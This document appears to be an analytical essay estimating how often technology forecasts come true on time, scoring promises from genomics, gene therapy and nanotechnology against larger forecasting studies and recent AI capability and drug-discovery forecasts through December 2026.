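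The score for one tool forecast depends on which predicted date is chosen. Clinton promised the finished genome by mid-2003, and it was finished by then. Collins and colleagues had expected it by the end of 2002, which was less than four months too early. The table counts the genome once, using Clinton's date. Using the earlier date would lower the share of tool forecasts that came true to 5 of 9, or 56%.

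### Why 38 forecasts are fewer than they look

The rule of succession treats each forecast as an independent trial with the same chance of success, but these forecasts are linked. Collins, alone or with colleagues, made 19 of the 38, including nine of the 12 that came true on time. His forecasts about John's care and mainstream genetic prediction both wrongly assumed that a few genes explain much of the risk of a common disease, so both fell short. Several of the forecasts met on time also depended on one advance, faster sequencing machines, which helped scientists to finish the human genome, sequence other organisms and cut the price of sequencing.

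Counting each author once is a rough way to allow for the dependence between forecasts by the same author. Four authors or groups made the 13 health forecasts: Collins and his colleagues, Drell and Adamson, Williamson, and Anderson. None of their forecasts came true on time. The rule of succession for 0 out of 4 gives 1/6, or 17%, with a credible interval from 0.5% to 52%. The evidence is worth somewhere between four and 13 independent cases, since Collins's eight health forecasts were at least partly independent of one another. A fair estimate of the chance that such a forecast comes true on time is therefore between 7% and 17%. If each author counts once, the interval for health overlaps the one for tools.

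Forecasts from the same programme also share a budget, a set of methods and a public mood. The pattern of tools arriving on time while benefits do not comes almost entirely from the Human Genome Project. In genomics, six of seven tool forecasts came true on time, but none of the 12 payoff forecasts did. Gene therapy has no tool forecast that can be scored, and none of its seven payoff forecasts came true on time. In nanotechnology, neither of the two tool forecasts came true on time, but one of the two payoff forecasts did, for a trillion dollars in sales. If nanotechnology's goals are included, one of six tool predictions and two of six payoff predictions came true on time, and both payoff successes are sales totals that count whole products. The one result common to all three programmes is that none of the 15 health outcomes that were forecast or set as goals arrived on time.

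## Are these three programmes a fair sample?

None of the 13 health forecasts came true on time, but the choice of programmes and promises could have biased this result. People who write about hype tend to pick programmes that disappointed, and the best-remembered promises may be bolder than what most experts believed at the time.

### The choice of programmes

Gene therapy is in such lists because of its reputation. Reynolds (2009), in *Gene Therapy's Tragedy*, notes that many observers had used its failed promises as a warning about stem cells, which were then the next big thing in medicine.

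Someone looking for promises that came true could find them too. President Kennedy said in 1961 that Americans should land on the Moon before the decade was out, and they did so in July 1969. In March 2020 Anthony Fauci, the US government's best-known infectious disease specialist, said that a COVID-19 vaccine would take a year to a year and a half. American regulators authorized the first one nine months later.

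But the sample could have made forecasters look worse. The 52 statements scored here leave out Congress's 1970 resolution calling for the conquest of cancer by 1976 and Margaret Heckler's hope for an early AIDS vaccine. The sample also covers the Human Genome Project, whose scientists met every technical goal that can be scored. And it takes in whole lists, such as Francis Collins's slide of six forecasts for 2010, so it includes easy forecasts that nobody quotes any more.

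### Why public promises are bold

A group of European researchers has studied how promises affect new technologies, in work called the "sociology of expectations". Borup, Brown and colleagues (2006) argue in *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* that expectations help bring a technology about by attracting investors, regulators and future users and giving each a part to play. Nerlich (2017), who studies the language of science, explains that when people describe a future, others act on the description, for example by investing, and so bring that future closer. According to Harro van Lente, quoted by Brown and Michael (2003) in *A Sociology of Expectations*, promises "mobilise attention, guide efforts and legitimate actions".

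If that is right, a scientist who needs money and allies has a reason to promise more than one who is only asked for an opinion. James Wilson, who led the trial in which Jesse Gelsinger died, listed this among the causes of the rush to test gene therapy in the 1990s. Biotechnology companies could then raise their value "almost entirely on promise", he wrote in the article that Reynolds quotes. The forecast that nanotechnology would be worth a trillion dollars was used in a similar way. Nanowerk found it repeated in business plans and funding applications.

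*Present at the Creation* (2005) is the best account of how officials chose their promises. In it, Neal Lane, who was President Clinton's science adviser, and Thomas Kalil, who worked on economic policy in the White House, describe their campaign for the National Nanotechnology Initiative. They told the science agencies to ask for more nanotechnology money than the budget office had allowed, and promised to fight for the increases. They also worked with researchers to find "ambitious but plausible" challenges that "would be easy to communicate to the public", such as the Library of Congress in a sugar cube. According to NSF's *NNI at 20 Years*, Kalil also helped to organize the competition for a new national research programme for which Mihail Roco's group wrote its proposal.

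Gallo (2009) traces the habit to the founding of the National Science Foundation in 1950. The foundation was politically weak, so its leaders learned to defend basic research by linking it to benefits for society.

Journalists add less exaggeration than scientists often suppose. In 2004 Tania Bubela and Timothy Caulfield of the University of Alberta compared 627 newspaper articles about genetics with the 111 scientific papers they reported on, and judged that 11% of the articles made moderately or highly exaggerated claims. But only 15% of the articles and 5% of the papers discussed any risks, so readers of either learned mostly about benefits.

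No survey recorded what the average geneticist expected in 2000, so nobody can measure how far the famous promises exceeded ordinary opinion, but the evidence suggests that they did. On the day that Collins forecast a transformation of medicine, Craig Venter declined to say which diseases would benefit first. The panel that reviewed gene therapy in 1995 refused to name a date, two months after W. French Anderson had named one. Paul Nurse called the plan to end cancer deaths by 2015 unjustifiable. The base rates therefore describe what a programme's leaders say in public, and a sceptical colleague's private guess would probably have been more accurate. They are a good guide to the next such promise, but not to the judgment of scientists in general.

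### Did bold goals help to bring about what they promised?

Lane and Kalil think the promises worked. Congress provided $422 million for nanotechnology in the first year, most of what Clinton had requested. By 2005 annual funding had passed $1 billion, and companies had spent $3.8 billion on nanotechnology research in 2004. About 1,200 start-ups had appeared, roughly half of them American. Lane and Kalil also believe that vivid programmes like this one helped persuade Clinton to seek nearly $3 billion more for research of all kinds.

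These figures mostly measure money and activity, and Lane and Kalil were asking for more of both. They also report that the share of articles on nanoscale science in leading journals rose from 1% in 1992 to over 5% in 2003, but the rise began eight years before the initiative.

The National Academies' *Persistent Forecasting of Disruptive Technologies* (2010) suggests testing a forecast instead by whether the decisions based on it turned out better than they would have without it. By that test a forecast can be wrong and still be worth making, but applying the test requires working out what would have happened otherwise. It also requires counting the losses, some of them serious. Andrew von Eschenbach cut other cancer research to pay for his priorities, and the 1995 panel worried that patients waiting for gene therapy would neglect their lungs.

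Computer chips are the best evidence that a forecast can help to fulfil itself. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, forecast that the number of components on a chip would keep doubling at a steady rate. From the early 1990s the American chip industry turned this forecast into a plan, publishing roadmaps with a date for each reduction in size so that the suppliers of machines and materials could be ready. Every company worked to the schedule partly because it expected its rivals to. Thousands of firms and a large market supported this plan. Firms could not have agreed on a similar schedule for curing diabetes by 2020, because nobody knew the steps.

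### What larger samples show

Taking large numbers of forecasts from old documents avoids the problem of relying on famous cases. In 1967 the American futurists Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener published a list of 100 innovations they thought "very likely" by 2000. Richard Albright asked eight technologists and futurists to rate each one on a five-point scale, from a remarkable prediction that came true down to "What were they thinking?". He counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was in the top two grades.

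*Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reports that about 45% of the forecasts passed. *What Can Past Technology Forecasts Tell Us About the Future?* (Albright, 2002) reports a rate of about 80% in computers and communications and 50% or less in each of the eight other fields. The panel rated forecasts of cheap worldwide communication, computers in business, satellite broadcasting to homes, and lasers highest. Two of the four worst-rated forecasts were about human hibernation.

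Kahn and Wiener had written that they "would probably agree with about 90-95 per cent" of such estimates. They also gave a shorter list of "less likely" innovations, on which they would accept an even bet, give or take a factor of five. Odds of five to one mean a probability of 83%, so Muehlhauser infers that they gave each of the 100 innovations on the longer list a higher probability than that. If so, their forecasts were correct about half as often as they expected.

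A larger project began at the Tauri Group, a consulting firm working for the US Department of Defense. Its first round covered 310 forecasts and its second covered 1,055, according to New Space Economy's *BryceTech Forecasting Retrospective Analysis and What It Says About Predicting Technology* (2026). The analysts counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30% of the forecast period before or after the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 would count as successful if the event happened between 1997 and 2003.

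By that rule, about 38% of forecasts for the next ten years succeeded, and 14% of those for longer periods. Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013) found in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts* that only the method used and how far ahead the forecast was made a significant difference to accuracy. Forecasters who extended measured trends did better than those who relied on opinion. Asking experts worked best for predicting whether something would happen, and extending trends worked best for predicting when.

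Open Philanthropy, an American grant-maker, then paid for a study of forecasts made at least ten years ahead. The study, *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts* (Mullins, 2018), collected 761 usable forecasts from 16 documents published between 1964 and 2000, and could check 435 of them. By the same 30% rule, 152 (35%) succeeded. The success rate was 37% for technology, 41% for population and 18% for the economy. It was about the same for forecasts ten years ahead as for those more than twenty years ahead, which contradicts the earlier finding that accuracy falls as forecasts look further ahead. In NASA's *Outlook for Space*, which extended trends, 19 of 28 forecasts succeeded, compared with 11 of 61 from a panel of experts that the RAND Corporation assembled in 1964.

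Military forecasts did much better. *Long-Term Forecasts of Military Technologies for a 20–30 Year Horizon* (Kott and Perconti, 2018) collected 81 forecasts for 2020 from five 1990s sources, including a thriller. Ten senior US Army scientists scored the forecasts they felt competent to judge, from 0 (false) to 1 (true), and the average was 0.76. Forecasts about information technologies, such as sensors and communications, averaged 0.87, while those about physical technologies, such as guns and vehicles, averaged 0.65. A gap this large would arise by chance less than once in 200 times.

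Part of that high score comes from the rules. A forecast counted as true if any country had built and tested the system, put it on sale or used it experimentally, even if no army had adopted it or gained anything from it. Kott and Perconti read "possible" as "will", which could only lower the score. But they left out vague statements, and they and all their judges worked for the army.

A small study also looked at forecasts in medicine. In 1981 forecasters predicted that nine developments in mental health care would happen and that nine others would not. Thirty years later, 13 of the 18 predictions had proved right. Someone tossing a coin would get at least 13 right about one time in 20.

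| Sample | Forecasts checked | What counted as success | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Albright | 100 | A panel judged that it had happened by 2000 | About 45% |
| Fye and colleagues | 310 | Happened within 30% of the forecast period | About 38% up to ten years, 14% beyond |
| Mullins | 435 | The same | 35% |
| Kott and Perconti | 81 | Built and tested, on sale or in trial use by 2020 | 76% (average score) |
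| Genomics, gene therapy and nanotechnology | 38 | The whole of it happened by the due date | 32% |

The 30% rule is looser than the one used for the three programmes because it allows some lateness, but the health forecasts would still score 0 out of 13. The deadline for Anderson's 1995 forecast would move from 2015 to 2021, but the forecast came true in about 2023. The deadline for the forecast that gene therapy would work for a few conditions would move from 2010 to about 2013, but that came true in 2017. The 30% rule is also stricter, because it fails forecasts that come true too early. Drell and Adamson expected complete genomes for 1,000 organisms by 2020, and scientists had them by 2010, so their forecast would count as a miss.

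### How far to trust these scores

Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed studies of past forecasts, including those above, to find out how far a grant-maker could rely on forecasts, and concluded that it was hard to learn much of value from the studies. Many old forecasts are too vague to score. For example, the RAND experts of 1964 expected "reliable weather forecasts" between 1972 and 1988 without saying what counted as reliable. Other forecasts are precise, but nobody kept the figures needed to check them. One from 1980 was that 400 cities would have passed a million people by 2000, but the people checking it found figures only for other years.

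Forecasters also rarely say how confident they are. Being right half the time is a good result for someone who claimed 50% confidence but a bad one for someone who claimed 90%. Nobody knows how hard the questions were either, and a forecaster can get a perfect score on easy ones, for example by predicting that the world's population will exceed a number it has nearly reached. Mullins calculates that a random guess would succeed 21% of the time and that most methods beat it, but Muehlhauser does not find that comparison convincing. The 21% figure depends on the range of dates from which the guesser is assumed to choose.

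It also matters who scores the forecasts. The futurist Andy Hines, on the blog Hinesight, puts the accuracy of his own group's forecasts at about 67%, and reports that the inventor Ray Kurzweil claimed 78% for his. Albright's outside panel gave Kahn and Wiener's forecasts 45%. The comparison is loose because the forecasts differ, but Collins and Roco also gave their own work high marks.

### Forecasts that were too cautious

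Solar power is the best-documented case of a technology that beat its forecasts. In 2010 the International Energy Agency projected that the world would have about 180 gigawatts of solar panels by 2024. The world reached that level by early 2015, and by the end of 2024 it had more than 2,200 gigawatts, about 12 times the projected amount. The agency says its projections show only the effects of announced government policies, but many planners used them as forecasts.

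The forecasts of cost were no better. Rupert Way and colleagues at Oxford reported in 2022 on 2,905 projections of how fast the cost of solar power would fall between 2010 and 2020. The average was 2.6% a year and none was as high as 6%. The cost actually fell by 15% a year, which takes about 80% off a price over ten years, compared with about 23% at 2.6% a year. Many of the models had a minimum cost built in, or a limit on how fast solar power could grow. The cost of solar panels has fallen by roughly a fifth or more each time the total number made has doubled, and demand rose as they got cheaper.

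Mobile phones are a more extreme case. According to a widely repeated account in The Economist, the consulting firm McKinsey told AT&T in the early 1980s to expect about 900,000 American subscribers by 2000. The actual number was about 109 million. The price of sequencing DNA also fell far faster than Collins expected, and some recent forecasts about AI were too cautious.

These cases have the same selection problem as gene therapy, since people retell them because the forecasters look foolish. *Assessing public forecasts to encourage accountability* (Funk, 2017) instead examined a whole set of forecasts, the "breakthrough technologies" named by MIT Technology Review. Only four had sales above $10 billion. Eight technologies that the magazine had not named also had sales above $10 billion, and three of those had passed $100 billion. Funk thinks the editors paid too much attention to new science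 and too little to products that companies improve year by year.

Companies make solar panels, phones and sequencing machines in large numbers and can measure the price and performance of each generation within a year or two, whereas a drug company may wait ten years to learn whether one molecule works. Cautious forecasts that come true early also count as "met on time", so adding them would raise the base rate without making a bold forecast any more likely to come true.

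### The hype cycle and Amara's law

Two popular ideas could explain why the benefits of genomics and gene therapy came late. Since 1995 Gartner, a research and consulting firm, has plotted current technologies on a curve that it calls the hype cycle. Interest in a technology climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and then rises slowly to a plateau of productive use. Gene therapy fits the curve well, with a peak in the mid-1990s, a trough after Gelsinger's death and a recovery from about 2012. The sociologist Nik Brown similarly describes biotechnology as swinging through "cycles of hype and disappointment".

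Gartner's hype cycle does badly as a general rule. In 2016 the investor Michael Mullany counted more than 200 technologies in the charts Gartner had published since 2000. Over 50 had appeared for a single year, and only a handful had moved through the curve roughly as expected from start to finish. The Economist estimated in 2024 that perhaps a fifth of breakthrough technologies follow the whole cycle, and that six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. On those figures, an investor who relies on the curve to predict a recovery will be wrong more often than not. In 2013 Van Lente and two colleagues compared the hype around gene therapy, internet telephony and high-temperature superconductors and found very different patterns. Gene therapy for cystic fibrosis is still in the trough after 30 years.

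The other idea is a saying by Roy Amara of the Institute for the Future, a Californian research group. As *The Perils of Prediction* gives it, we overestimate changes in the short term and underestimate them in the long term. Collins made the same point in 2010, defending the genome project. The scoring rule cannot be applied to the saying, because the short term has no stated length. But if the saying held in general, short-range forecasts would tend to come true late and long-range ones early.

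The large samples do not show that. Fye and colleagues found that forecasts were as likely to be too early as too late. Mullins found the same, with no clear trend in the errors as forecasts got longer. Both results cover only forecast events that had happened. Of the 423 long-range forecasts Mullins analysed statistically, 236 had come true at some date and 187 had not. Some of the 187 were figures for population or the economy, which can miss in either direction, but many were things that people had expected and never got. More than half of the innovations Kahn and Wiener forecast had also not arrived after 33 years, which is long enough to test the second half of the saying.

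Expert panels made both kinds of mistake. In that analysis, 19 of their 58 forecasts came true, on average six years early, and the other 39 had not come true. Solar power and mobile phones support Amara's saying, and so does Funk's count of what the magazine missed. But nobody has yet systematically counted the technologies that forecasters failed to foresee, and Kott and Perconti name this as the main gap in their own study. The saying could be true of technology as a whole and still be a poor guide to any one promise.

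### How far the base rates should move

Although the three programmes are famous disappointments, their overall record looks ordinary by these standards. Their overall rate of 32% is close to the 35% that Mullins found, and their 38% for availability and market claims is almost the same as the 37% for long-range technology forecasts.

Six of the nine tool milestones were met, a rate between the 45% of Albright's panel and the 76% of the military study. One way to combine a small sample with a larger record is to add imaginary cases that succeed at the larger record's rate. Adding ten at 45% gives 10.5 successes in 19, or 55%, and adding ten at 76% gives 72%. The military study is the closer comparison because it measured only whether a thing existed and worked, so about 60% to 70% is reasonable.

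The same method can be used for health, where the rule of succession gave 7% if all 13 forecasts were independent and 17% if they amounted to only four independent cases. Adding ten imaginary cases at the 37% rate for technology raises these figures to 16% and 26%. Adding only four gives 9% and 18%. How many to add is a matter of judgment, but there is reason to add few, because success in the large samples hardly ever meant that patients were better off, and because those samples include many modest forecasts, whereas the 13 were mostly bold. A fair estimate is therefore that a bold health forecast has about a 10% to 20% chance of coming true on time, slightly higher than the three programmes suggest by themselves.

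## How have forecasts about AI and science turned out so far?

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two of the founders of AI research, forecast that within ten years a computer would discover and prove an important new mathematical theorem. In 1996 a program proved the Robbins conjecture, an algebra problem from the 1930s. That might count on a generous reading, but people had stated the conjecture and set up the search. The first clear case came in May 2026, 58 years after the deadline. Most other forecasts about AI and science that give a date are less than ten years old, so only a few can be judged yet.

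### Two forecasts that ran ahead of events

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks underlies today's AI, told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, the doctors who read medical scans. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than them within five years. According to The New Republic, he added, "It might be 10 years", which would be the autumn of 2026.

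Since then, the number of radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10%, and there is a shortage (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*). In May 2026 employers were advertising 7,469 radiology jobs, and the average salary in 2025 was $571,000. AI has added to the demand by making scans cheaper and faster to produce, so doctors order more of them. Radiologists also advise other doctors and carry out procedures, and US public insurance programmes pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading.

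Joshua Gans, an economist who was in the audience, separates Hinton's prediction from his advice. The prediction was that AI would read scans better than people do. In 2025 Hinton said he had meant only image analysis, and that he had been right about the direction but wrong about the timing (The Decoder's *Geoffrey Hinton's wildly overconfident AI prediction failed*). A Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women gives this narrow version some support. Breast screening in which AI sorted the scans found 29% more cancers than the usual double reading, with 44% fewer readings by radiologists. But radiologists still made the decisions, and the trial covered only one kind of scan, so it is fair to call the prediction partly met. The advice was worse. The New Republic's writer, a doctor in training, knew people who had chosen other careers because of such forecasts.

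Demis Hassabis said in 2025 that Isomorphic Labs would have AI-designed drugs in clinical trials by the end of that year. In January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026 (Reuters, *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline*, 2026). He later said he "misspoke" and had meant preclinical tests, according to Quartz (2026). The forecast is still marked "not met" because he corrected it after the deadline.

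The new deadline is less than four weeks away. On 17 November Isomorphic Labs (2026) announced $5 billion of new funding and positive preclinical results, but said its first programmes were still heading "towards clinical trials". The company was founded in 2021, so it has taken about as long to get this far as the five and a half years that Eli Lilly's researchers estimated for an ordinary project, although it spent part of that time building its software.

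### Forecasts that were too cautious

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked when an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The median answer was 2030 among AI specialists and 2035 among forecasters with a proven record. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached the gold-medal score in July 2025.

The best-documented forecast that was too cautious is the "biological anchors" report, which Ajeya Cotra wrote in 2020 to estimate when AI would match human abilities. She started from the roughly 10^23 calculations used to train GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time. She then made several guesses at how many a human-level system would need, some based on the human brain and one on all the animal brains in evolutionary history, and took a weighted average. She also estimated how fast "effective" computing power would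 grow. This is actual computing power multiplied by the improvement in algorithms, which lets each calculation achieve more. Her forecast centred on the 2050s.

Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* traces the error mostly to one number. Cotra expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, but by later estimates they improved by about 200%. Effective computing power grew 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. The gap between GPT-3 and the requirement was roughly a factor of a trillion. Closing it takes about 22 years at 3.6-fold a year and about 12 years at 10.7-fold, which is the difference between 2042 and 2032. (Cotra's own date was later still, partly because her model assumed that spending would eventually slow.)

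Cotra had warned that algorithms were the part she had researched least. She relied mainly on a study of image recognition, an easy task on which researchers had already made most of the simple improvements. She was largely right about spending and chip prices, but she gave less than a 10% chance to dates that many forecasters now treat as the middle of the range. Her forecast is formally "not yet due".

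OpenAI underestimated its own models over a much shorter period. In *AI progress and recommendations*, published on 6 November 2025, the company wrote that it expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" of more significant ones in 2028 and beyond.

### Mathematics in 2026

The significant discoveries came within a year. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture Paul Erdős made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Erdős believed that the maximum number of such pairs grows only slightly faster than the number of points. The model showed that some arrangements have many more pairs than that. Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* (2026).

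On 8 September OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of seven problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The question is whether the equations of fluid flow can break down and give infinite speeds. About 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours and proved that the equations can break down if a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. A computer checked the proof. Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) describes a dispute over credit between OpenAI and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a proof, made with heavy use of AI, that needs no outside force. In the same month researchers using AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed that had been perhaps the most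 famous open problem in mathematics.

Test scores rose just as fast. FrontierMath is a set of very hard math problems run by the research group Epoch AI. When Epoch launched the hardest part, Tier 4, in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of it. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version, and Epoch declared the tier saturated, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026).

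Progress on elliptic curves was slower. Mathematicians have studied the fractional solutions of these equations for centuries, and a curve's rank measures how plentiful those solutions are. Between August and November 2026, searches that used AI raised the record rank from at least 29 to at least 32. But they relied on a technique that Noam Elkies pioneered in 2006, and nobody knows whether ranks have a limit. Quanta Magazine's *Race to find high-ranking curves shows AI's current limits* (2026) treats the episode as a sign of what AI cannot yet do.

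People also still have to find the mistakes. On 6 October OpenAI released a large set of results from an internal model. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026).

### How much faster research has become

AI companies publish the most detailed measurements, and these cover research on AI itself. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (18 November 2026) estimates that in October the company's agents finished, without help, 46% of the delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to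 run finished models.

The success rates for longer and shorter tasks fit that unevenness. If agents failed at random as the hours passed, they would complete about 21% of tasks twice as long (0.46 × 0.46). They completed 35%, so the kind of task probably matters more than its length. Alternatively, researchers may choose more carefully which long tasks to hand over. OpenAI acknowledges that the mix of tasks changed during the year, so better models may account for only part of the improvement.

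Research judgment has improved less. The researchers OpenAI interviewed complained of "AI slop" and said people came up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed. But they also said OpenAI's coding agent had helped produce important insights for Astra's successor.

METR, an outside group that tests AI models, spent 11 weeks at Anthropic trying to measure the overall effect. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) found that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about 1.9 times as fast as before. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how the analysts treat the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 if they include other companies' models. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. Outsiders cannot check this, because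 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

Cotra, who now works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argues that a doubling implies a much larger effect on the researchers. Her steps, in Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, are these:

1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more computing power. If computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2.5 to 3 times as fast to double the total. (Epoch's growth rates, a factor of 3.6 a year for computing and 3.0 for algorithms, give about 3.2.)
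2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally, the pace rises only with the square root of labour, so a pace two to three times as fast needs four to nine times as much labour.
3. Faster work uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost has to keep growing. Cotra guesses that it is now about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally report a boost of about 12 times, but people can misjudge this badly. In METR's 2025 experiment, 16 experienced programmers took 19% longer when they could use AI but believed it had made them about 20% faster. Although the tools have improved greatly since then, the programmers' misjudgment is a reason to give the staff's figure little weight. Cotra's tenfold estimate depends on METR's figure of 1.9 and on her assumption that labour and computing matter equally.

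Evidence about scientists outside the AI companies is thinner. The largest study, by Qianyue Hao and colleagues in Nature in 2026, analysed 41.3 million papers in the natural sciences. Scientists who used AI in their work published about three times as many papers as those who did not, and received nearly five times as many citations. But productive scientists may be quicker to adopt AI, and more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries. Research that used AI also covered a range of topics nearly 5% narrower. In May 2025 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said it had no confidence in the data behind a widely reported 2024 paper by one of its students. The paper had seemed to give better evidence because it described a company that introduced an AI tool to its scientists in random order, and it reported that they then discovered 44% more materials.

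### Does powerful AI exist in December 2026?

In March 2025 Anthropic told the White House that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a late 2025 article from the AI safety group Redwood Research, judges this forecast by whether AI can do essentially all the work of AI research, all the remote work of most scientific laboratories and most office jobs that people can do remotely. It counts the forecast as false if AI clearly cannot do this work by the start of July 2027, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true.

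Today's models do not pass this test. Mathematics is the only field in which they clearly do what Nobel-level experts could not. The Navier–Stokes agents worked on their own for days, but they had a precise question and a proof that a computer could check. On ordinary research tasks, OpenAI's agents still fail more often than they succeed, and the company says people set the priorities and judge the results. Nobody has reported a result in biology on the scale of those in mathematics.

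Redwood also described the milestones for an on-track year. By March 2026, agents would succeed at most tasks that take an engineer a day. By September, they would succeed at most tasks that take many months, and engineers would work about five times as fast. By December, agents would have taken over research engineering completely. OpenAI's agents finished 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks in October, so they are far behind this schedule on working alone. If Cotra is right, Anthropic may be ahead of it on speed. Anthropic has told investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The forecast has some months left to run, so its mark is "not yet due".

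Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in October 2025 that the company would have an intern-level AI research assistant by September 2026 (eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here*). On 6 September the company announced that it had succeeded, in an earlier report also called OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). It defines such an assistant as a system that can do well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. But people had stepped in on more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours, and the report gives no success rate for tasks of several days. The target was met by OpenAI's own measurement, though a strict scorer could call it only partly met.

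In March 2025, Amodei forecast that AI would be writing 90% of code by that September. Redwood judged that this had not happened, though Claude probably wrote most of Anthropic's committed code by then. The forecast is rated "partly met" because that is more than half of the share he predicted. AI's share has risen since, and if it has passed 90%, the rating should be "met late". Amodei did not specify whose code he meant, so the question is hard to settle.

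### Drugs designed with AI

As of October 2026 the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The closest is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill on which the FDA should decide in early 2027. Whether it counts as an AI drug is open to dispute, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with older physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed rule for how much of the work AI has to do.

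Some early drug candidates have failed. In 2020, the British company Exscientia and its Japanese partner announced DSP-1181, a treatment for obsessive-compulsive disorder, as the first AI-designed drug to enter human trials. They dropped it after Phase I. BenevolentAI's eczema treatment failed in Phase II in 2023.

Madura Jayatunga and colleagues counted the trial results of AI-discovered drugs up to the end of 2023 in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of the 24 drugs that had completed Phase I, 21 (88%) succeeded. In Phase II, 4 of 10 (40%) succeeded. Norstella's success rates for the whole industry are 47% in Phase I and 28% in Phase II.

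The Phase I advantage depends on the comparison, since the FDA's guide puts the usual success rate at about 70%. Companies can also raise their success rate in these safety trials by choosing targets that other drugs have already shown to be safe. There is much less evidence about Phase II, where 4 of 10 drugs succeeded. If all success rates are assumed equally likely beforehand, as in the rule of succession, that result gives a 95% credible interval from 17% to 69%, which includes the industry's 28%.

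If AI drugs kept their Phase I and Phase II success rates, and did no better than other drugs in Phase III and at approval, about 18 in 100 entering trials would reach patients, compared with 6.7 in 100 for the industry. With an ordinary Phase II rate, about 12 in 100 would. Either would be a large gain, though the trials would take just as long.

The strongest evidence that an AI-designed drug might work comes from rentosertib, which Insilico Medicine developed for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs and usually kills within a few years. AI helped choose the drug's target, a protein called TNIK, and design the molecule. In a Phase II trial that Insilico reported in Nature Medicine in 2025, doctors in China randomly assigned 71 patients to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks, with 17 or 18 patients in each group.

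The trial mainly tested safety. Side effects of any kind appeared in 71% of patients on the placebo and in 72% to 83% of those on the drug. The amount of air patients could force out of their lungs rose by an average of 98 millilitres in the group on the highest daily dose and fell by 20 millilitres in the placebo group.

The difference of about 119 millilitres is promising, since patients with this disease normally lose lung function. But the 95% confidence intervals for the two groups were wide, from 11 to 186 millilitres for the drug and from −116 to 76 for the placebo. Combining them gives an interval for the difference of about −11 to 248 millilitres, which narrowly includes zero. The researchers also compared three doses, which raises the odds that one of them looked good by luck. A larger and longer trial is needed to settle whether the drug works.

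### The scores

| Statement | Speaker and date | Due | About | Mark and lag in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A computer discovers and proves an important theorem | Simon and Newell, 1958 | 1968 | Tool | Met late (2026, a lag of 58 years) |
| AI better than radiologists | Hinton, 2016 | Autumn 2026 | Tool | Partly met (some image reading) |
| Human-level AI | Cotra, 2020 | 2050s | Tool | Not yet due |
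| Olympiad gold medal | AI specialists, 2022 | 2030 | Tool | Met on time (2025) |
| 90% of code written by AI | Amodei, 2025 | September 2025 | Tool | Partly met |
| Trials of AI-designed drugs at Isomorphic Labs | Hassabis, 2025 | End of 2025 | Availability | Not met (nearly 1 year so far) |
| Powerful AI | Anthropic, 2025 | Early 2027 | Tool | Not yet due |
| Research assistant at intern level | Altman, 2025 (goal) | September 2026 | Tool | Met on time (by OpenAI's measurement) |
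| Very small discoveries | OpenAI, 2025 | 2026 | Tool | Met on time |
| More significant discoveries | OpenAI, 2025 | 2028 | Tool | Met on time (2026) |

Of the six tool forecasts that have been resolved, three came true on time, compared with six of nine in the earlier programmes. The count doesn't give a reliable base rate because it is small, it covers well-known forecasts, and two of the three tool successes come from one OpenAI statement.

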